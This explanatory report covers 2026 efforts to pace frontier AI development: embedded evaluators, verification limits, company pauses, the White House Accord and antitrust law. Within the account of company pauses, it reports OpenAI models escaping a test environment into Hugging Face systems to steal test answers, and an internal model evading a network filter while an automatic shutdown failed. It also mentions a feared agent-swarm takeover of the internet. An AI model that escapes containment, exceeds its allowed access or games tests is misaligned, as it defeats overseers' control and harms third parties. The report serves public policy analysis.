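OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations on 16 November 2026. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. The agreements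 also concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so a rival would learn little from them about how fast OpenAI is advancing.

Six people are very few for a company of this size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should be financially independent and hold no shares in the company, but a rival might still want a say in who they are.

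### Measuring a company's pace

Separately from the embedded team, METR also tested how well outsiders can measure the speed of AI development. Between August and October 2026, its researchers studied Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

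Inside access let METR include models that Anthropic had not released, which raised the estimated speed-up on the company's own index of tests to 1.9 times, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published earlier. But METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If an agreement had capped it at 1.5, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to include speed limits. These would be easier to enforce if they applied to chips or training runs instead of capability itself.

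Readers also have to take much of METR's work on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative, because Anthropic redacted that evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. Evidence that would convince a rival of how fast a company is developing AI may therefore also help that rival develop it faster.

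People who see the same evidence can still disagree about what it means. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If a slowdown depends on such a threshold, the agreement has to name who decides when a company has reached it.

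### The hardest gaps

**Hidden and scattered chips.** According to the draft treaty, probably no state has a large secret AI facility today, but this will likely become harder to rule out as governments take AI more seriously. Cheating may not require a large site. A hundred sites with 16 chips each would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices and, if they could work together with no loss of efficiency, would perform 10^24 operations in a week. In practice, long-distance connections would slow them down, though distributed training is improving. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

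The draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal run just under the 10^24 limit could match DeepSeek-R1 after 15 months. After two years, the 16 unmonitored chips could do in 80 days what would once have taken them two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute about sevenfold by itself.

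The speed-up at Anthropic makes this concern more pressing. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause it, so an inspector who only counted chips would have missed it.

METR attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up to the use of AI in its own development, though it considers that figure very uncertain. Most checks on chips try to distinguish training a model from running one, but using an AI system to do research only involves running it. The limits on connections between chips would not prevent such research.

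The draft treaty called for a halt before AI could automate much of AI research, and warned that a later agreement would need more invasive controls on the use of existing models. By late 2026, that warning applied at least in part. Inspectors would need to see what companies ask their models to do, which means reading internal logs or working alongside staff. A rule that only older models may help with research would be somewhat easier to check, because inspectors would need to know only which model was being used, not what it was working on.

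Companies would want to continue safety research during a slowdown, and much of it uses the same experiments as capability research. At OpenAI, the interpretability company Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models to help with alignment and with debugging training runs. Finding a fault in training may make a model safer, more capable, or both. An inspector can check how many chips a project uses but has to judge its purpose. Requiring companies to publish their safety research, as the AI Futures Project suggests, would let others question that judgement but would also spread any capability gains.

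### Ready now or years away

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, given strong political will. Scher and colleagues believed that the whole package in their 2025 draft treaty would work if governments adopted it immediately. Frontier training still needed thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count by hand. Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter a breakout. In Gan's main example, a one-in-three chance of catching it in time is enough.

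But Scher and Thiergart also wrote that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before use. Chips were probably not secure enough to resist a well-funded state, and methods for testing what a model can do were immature.

These judgements are compatible because access can replace technology. An inspector who can walk through a data centre, question its staff and read its logs has much less need for a tamper-proof chip. So verification is probably good enough now for limits on chips and large training runs among companies that answer to the same government, which can order them to admit inspectors. Between the United States and China, it is good enough only if both accept very intrusive inspections, and the main benefit of better hardware would be to let them reveal less.

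Checking limits on algorithms and on research by AI systems is further off. Embedded evaluators are the most promising method, but the first teams are small and only began work in the autumn of 2026.

If governments wait for an agreement before developing guarantee processors, the pause could collapse before the first one is ready. The processors might take two years to design and test, and in Gan's main example, cooperation ends after 18.9 months.

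## What AI companies have promised and done

AI companies have offered to restrain themselves since at least 2018, usually on the condition that others act first. Such an offer changes the incentives to race if it lowers what a company gains by racing alone (T), raises what it keeps when it restrains alone (S), or makes rivals more confident that it will hold back. By December 2026, the companies had slightly raised that confidence but barely changed T or S.

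### Promises before 2026

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The difficulty in a game of chicken is settling who yields, and the charter does this in advance, at least for OpenAI. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it has kept competing with Anthropic, Google and xAI.

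In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every key developer. They wanted governments to impose one if companies did not act quickly. No leading company announced a pause, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched xAI the same year.

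Amodei thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Gan's model supports a similar conclusion, since delay has little value in the model unless safety research progresses in the meantime.

Two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, in an agreement backed by a new international organisation. It did not propose a rate.

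The most worked-out plan from this period is *Coordinated pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and pause related work.
4. Developers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
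5. Work resumes only once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes a company comply. Companies could pause voluntarily, with only public pressure to hold them to it. Developers could sign an agreement to pause under set conditions. They could all use the same auditor and agree to pause whenever any of their models fails the auditor's tests. Or the law could require both the tests and the pauses.

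The payoffs depend most on whether rivals stop too. A company that finds something dangerous in its own model and pauses alone falls behind because it tested honestly. If its rivals also pause, honest testing puts it at much less of a disadvantage. Public pressure probably can't get rivals to pause in a prisoner's dilemma, but an agreement or a shared auditor might, provided that a company that kept going would be penalized.

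### Clauses about competitors

Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks that specify the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. A framework can limit speed indirectly, because a company has to wait if its safeguards are not ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic, in the first version of its framework, committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

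Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry-wide measures. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

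Other companies have made similar reservations. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to say so publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's wording may change, because the company was rewriting its framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

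Competitor clauses reverse the usual conditional commitment, in which a company that is racing promises to slow down once its rivals do. A company with a competitor clause has safeguards and reserves the right to weaken them once a rival operates without them. If all the companies can see what the others are doing, both rules have the same possible outcomes, with either all of them careful or none. When they are unsure, a company with a competitor clause keeps its safeguards, while a company waiting for others to slow down keeps racing.

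A competitor clause mainly protects the company that wrote it. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, that company gets 1.0 if it races when its rival does, instead of the 0.6 it would get by restraining alone. The clause could also deter the rival, whose payoff from racing would fall from 3.2 to 1.0. But a statement that a company *may* relax its safeguards is a weak threat. The clause also lets the least careful developer cause everyone else to loosen their safeguards, even if that developer never signed anything.

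Anthropic's policy also says the company will try to follow its own industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The update does not commit the company to pausing, but it confirms that the policy does not prevent a pause.

### June to August 2026

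In June, Anthropic called for a pause, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. The company conceded that one developer could pause more easily alone, but said this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI, by contrast, said that week that decisions about pace should not be left to any one company and that democratic governments must set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

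Anthropic's offer is a threshold promise. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, did not believe it was a genuine call to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* had called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because some rival would always refuse. Every threshold promise is open to this complaint because it requires nothing until others join, which is also why it is safe to offer. A more specific weakness is that Anthropic didn't say which companies had to join, what would start or end the pause, or who would oversee it, so no rival could complete the bargain by signing.

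The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in late July. Its 1,171 listed signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the tools for deliberately pacing the whole frontier do not exist yet, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause.

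John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, made the best case for the statement. He signed because it helps create common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate, and he wanted them to start designing these without waiting for the government. Such common knowledge has some value in a stag hunt, but less than it seems, because most of the signatories don't control their companies' budgets. Amodei is one of the few exceptions.

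That same month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reports that the company had since paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring now used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company also suspected that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's framework.

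This was close to a real-world test of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. OpenAI found dangerous behaviour in its own models, paused and announced it publicly. Anthropic, its main rival, did not pause. Four days earlier, according to Axios, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but there was no agreed test that OpenAI could use to check.

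OpenAI had its own reasons to pause. A break-in by its own models harms OpenAI in particular, whereas a company acting alone has little reason to reduce a risk that everyone shares. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. So a company can lose staff by moving too fast as well as by slowing down.

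### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei gave two reasons for this change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

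The essay proposes three steps. First, every frontier company would have embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

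Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. A limit on the overall pace, or a pause, would be the hardest. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compared this to treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent.

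Only limits on a company's own rate of progress would directly change what it gains by racing. Anthropic left those limits to its second step, which it made conditional on others. The first step, which it took alone, concerns information. This order is sensible because a conditional promise needs someone to check the condition, but it means that Anthropic's unconditional commitment in September did not slow anything down.

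*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis wrote in the evening that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

AI company leaders agreed to different things. Altman was the most specific. He promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and wrote that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He also said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Musk soon added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

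Musk's version could make an agreement harder to keep. Companies that research at full speed but release less would widen the gap between their internal models and what rivals can see, and that gap undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile but detailed account. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic. The releases are weak evidence about whether the companies are pacing development, since both had probably trained these models before the essay appeared. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before is also weak evidence, because most of the models it covers came out before the essay.

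OpenAI did stop again that month, but because of a new breach. On 20 September an internal model got around a network filter to consult an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed reinforcement learning 11 days later with internet access barred, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

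### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out four layers of control that a company should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
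- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply.

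Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had responded to Amodei's essay by telling companies to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel. The Accord roughly fits that description, but no clause limits how fast a company may develop AI, so it leaves the race unchanged in Gan's model.

### The November essay

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement, and pacing the frontier. The essay also describes what Anthropic had already done alone. Freedom Bunker gives these actions:

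- It put off pretraining its next frontier model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its work on security and alignment by then.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it does not use that model for research on future models. Safety work is exempt.
- It is holding back general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.
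- It assesses the risks before more powerful training runs, and its Responsible Scaling Officer signs off on them.
- It has given outside evaluators employee-like access.
- It has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and locked down the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models.
- It has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment and security, with more than 100 to follow.

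The delay and the 14-day wait are the closest any company has come to a pacing rule. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait is similar to the AI Futures Project's proposal that only models at least nine months old should help with research, but it is about a twentieth as long. Researchers can also keep using the previous model during the two weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

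OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would measure capability largely by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and has decided to publish its own progress on that score even though the information is competitively sensitive.

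OpenAI also complained that it makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It is like a player in a stag hunt who can't see the other hunters. Publishing its perplexity helps a little, and would help more if rivals did the same and someone outside the company checked the figures.

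### Words, matched actions and limits

| Step in 2026 | Did rivals match it? | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Staff of several companies signed | None |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, summer | No | Temporary, set by OpenAI |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic, announced September | OpenAI followed in November | None |
| OpenAI's 11-day training pause, September | None announced | Temporary, set by OpenAI |
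| White House Accord, September | Six companies signed together | None |
| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, November | None announced | Temporary, set by Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | None announced | Continuing, set by Anthropic |
| OpenAI's published perplexity, November | None announced | None |

By early December 2026, no company had accepted a limit on its speed that anyone else could enforce. The companies matched each other on evaluators and audits, which reveal or reduce danger without much reducing anyone's lead. Any company that slowed down did so alone, for weeks, and decided for itself when to speed up again. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

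The short pauses are real restraint but weak evidence that the incentive to race has changed. In Gan's model of three competing companies, arriving six weeks late lowers a racing company's expected payoff by a little under 4 percent, and the added safety makes up for most of that loss. Even a company that cares only about itself therefore loses very little by briefly delaying alone. Each further month adds less safety, while the loss from arriving later stays about the same, so only long delays need an agreement.

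Amodei believes that a company can influence its rivals by example, without an agreement. In what the essays call a "race to the top", a company adopts a good practice, recruits cite it as their reason for joining, and rivals copy it to avoid losing candidates. Amodei says that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join. If a practice does attract recruits, it raises S a little, because the careful company gains staff. The spread of embedded evaluators fits this account. A slower pace is harder to spread this way, because falling behind is likely to matter more to a company than gaining a few good hires.

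### Doubts about the companies' motives

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but shouldn't set the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares, and that Anthropic will revise them when they get in its way. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, who have power only because the government put them there. He predicts that evaluators who are paid a fraction of what the staff around them earn will end up applying for jobs at Anthropic.

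Others make the charge of regulatory capture more bluntly. The Washington Examiner column *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's safety proposals to an approval process designed by drug companies to be so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know this was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

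The timing of Anthropic's delay has also drawn suspicion. Tech Trenches notes that the company first disclosed the delay in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors, and presented it as safety leadership only after the shares had begun trading on 19 November. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day the essay came out, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay happened, because a false statement there carries legal risk.

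Amodei says that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. He agrees with critics of self-regulation that nobody should trust it "as a complete solution", and asks for a law for that reason. Anthropic also says in its policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. OpenAI postponed its share sale, which Altman attributed to the amount of safety work the company had to do. If safety was the real reason, the delay was a bigger sacrifice than any statement.

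Self-interest is a weak objection to a pacing agreement as such, because companies in the models care only about their own interests and an agreement holds only if every party gains. The motive matters more when the companies are unequal. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a clear leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard races. A leading company's call to slow down is therefore weak evidence of whether the others would agree to do so. A rule that burdened newcomers but didn't slow the leaders would protect the leaders' profits without changing the race between them.

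### Too weak, or harmful

Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei wants from Congress but thinks Anthropic's own conduct falls far short. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the "top" in the company's race to the top "woefully inadequate". He argues that by racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, Anthropic pulls its rivals along in both races. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place. The calibrated models support the complaint that Anthropic's measures are too small. In Gan's scenario, a common rule that delays all three companies by 12 months still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, while Anthropic's delay is six weeks and applies to only one company.

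Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz thinks Amodei gives no argument for this claim.

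Some critics think pacing would do damage even if everyone meant well. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies based in one country would decide how fast the technology should advance, the Los Angeles Times reported. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, wrote that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Both objections apply to the common rules that the models support, but not to a company that slows down by itself. A wider agreement would partly meet Gomez's objection, but it would also add parties who could refuse to join.

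Delay also means more deaths if AI speeds up medicine. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, takes this seriously but still thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities would be worth having.

The most common objection is that Chinese companies would catch up. Amodei agrees that this limits how much American companies can slow down, writing that Chinese projects will pull ahead if the slowdown is longer than the American lead. He says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay is well within it, but the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for is not, unless China slows down too.

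## Antitrust law and proposed pacing laws

Every limit on speed that an AI company accepted in 2026 was self-imposed. One reason is that an agreement between competitors to slow down might violate antitrust law.

Antitrust law is designed to keep competitors in something like a prisoner's dilemma. If rival manufacturers all agreed to produce less, they could charge more, so the law makes such agreements risky and leaves each manufacturer tempted to undercut the rest. A pacing agreement has the same structure as a cartel, even though it is meant to protect the public.

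In Gan's two-party example, a binding agreement gives each party a payoff of 2.5, compared with 1.0 from a race. If signing also brings an expected legal cost from fines, damages and legal fees, the agreement is worth signing only if that cost is below 1.5. Courts also generally refuse to enforce contracts that break antitrust law, so a company could not count on collecting a deposit or penalty from a rival that cheated. Antitrust law therefore most hinders the binding promises that can solve a prisoner's dilemma, and it does not restrict a company that slows down alone.

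### Automatic and case-by-case illegality

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every agreement "in restraint of trade", but the Supreme Court has long read this as covering only unreasonable restraints. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide markets, rig bids or restrict output. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

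An agreement among AI companies to cap training compute looks like a restriction on output. If a court treated it as one, a safety argument would probably not make it lawful. Courts would be much more likely to apply the rule of reason to joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

Even under the rule of reason, companies may not be able to defend a pacing agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider an argument that competition itself was dangerous. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Companies would probably have to show that pacing made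 competition work better, for instance because customers can't judge whether a model is safe.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence includes the executives' replies to the essay and the employees' July statement. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

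*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. This may weaken the case, because the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and the executives endorsed different things and did not set a limit.

Public statements can create antitrust risk even without an agreement. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case accusing U-Haul of inviting a rival to raise prices, without alleging that the rival had accepted. "We will slow down if you do" is a similar offer. A court might treat it more leniently if it were made for safety, but a conditional commitment carries more legal risk than slowing down unilaterally.

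### What existing protections cover

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies that do research together. Courts must judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason, and if the companies notify the government of the venture, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages rather than the usual triple damages. AI companies could use the Act to share a laboratory for alignment research. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, except to stop them misusing each other's confidential information, and a promise by each company to limit its own capability research is almost exactly that kind of agreement. Holland & Knight calls the Act's protection partial.

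Companies have more freedom to share warnings than to agree to pause. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice announced that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 gives explicit antitrust protection for sharing information about vulnerabilities and incidents, and a draft bill in June 2026 would have renewed it, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover coordination on pace, output or release dates. So companies could probably tell each other that a model had failed a test for dangerous capabilities, as Alaga and Schuett's pausing plan requires, but might break the law by agreeing to pause in response.

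A company can also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Neither stops private plaintiffs from suing, so a letter would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

Informal government approval offers little protection against antitrust claims. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to keep petrol prices up. The Court held that tacit approval gave no immunity because the companies had not used the procedure Congress had set. By the same reasoning, a limit on the pace of AI development could still be illegal if companies agreed to it in a voluntary accord signed at the White House, whereas a law ordering them to slow down would remove the need for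 an agreement between them.

Competitors may, however, jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, even if agreeing to the same limit among themselves would risk antitrust liability. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that joint efforts to obtain legislation do not violate the Sherman Act, even if the legislation would restrict competition.

### Whether to wait for an exemption

Amodei wrote in September that some useful coordination would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

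Current and former antitrust officials were unreceptive to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that it would keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law was sufficient and promised a meeting to any frontier company with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's job, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

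Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of agreement. Amodei wanted a waiver to discuss an agreement on speed, and none of the officials approves one in these statements. Companies have little reason to wait for Congress before running joint tests or setting common security standards, but good reason to wait before agreeing to a joint cap on compute.

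European law addresses the problem more explicitly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit production, technical development or investment. It exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable to that progress and substantial competition remains. A pacing agreement could qualify only if safer development counted as progress.

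In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. A pacing agreement would hold back a dangerous technology rather than a protective one, but the case shows that the Commission will punish an agreement about technology even if the companies do not fix prices. Berger notes in *Emerging antitrust risks in the expanded use of AI* that competitors who use the same pricing algorithm will probably breach Article 101 even if they never directly agree. A shared auditor whose findings made every company pause could raise a similar question.

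### A law as a common rule

A law that sets one speed limit for everyone avoids most of these problems. In Gan's model of three competing companies, each company also loses much less by delaying under such a law, because none falls behind the others in the contest for the prize.

Fines would have to be very large to enforce the rule. On Gan's figures, a company that raced while the other two kept the rule would raise its expected payoff from about 1.6 to 2.2, where 1 is the value of its business without the prize. It would pay the fine only if no catastrophe happened, which has a chance of about 60 percent. To offset the gain of about 0.6, the fine would therefore have to be about 1, the value of the whole business, even if regulators were certain to catch the breach.

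An order to stop is more practical because it removes the lead that makes cheating worthwhile. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But a national law cannot bind foreign rivals, which limits how long it can hold domestic companies back.

### Compute floors, lags and risk caps

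The AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that the government introduce its rules in stages. The government could order a temporary pause with almost no preparation, then replace the pause with either compute floors or a delay before new models may be used to help with research. It would cap risk only once it had competent assessors.

The compute floors would reserve at least 70 percent of a company's compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. Auditors inside the company would check how it used its chips. A company might try to get around the customer floor by having an outside firm generate training data with the company's models and send it back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use.

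The safety floor is harder to enforce because safety and capability research overlap, so the group wants companies to publish the safety work. A company that used its safety chips for capability research would then fund the work alone and share the results with all its competitors. But a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would start with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked. Even then, the group assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, doubling the effective share for capability research.

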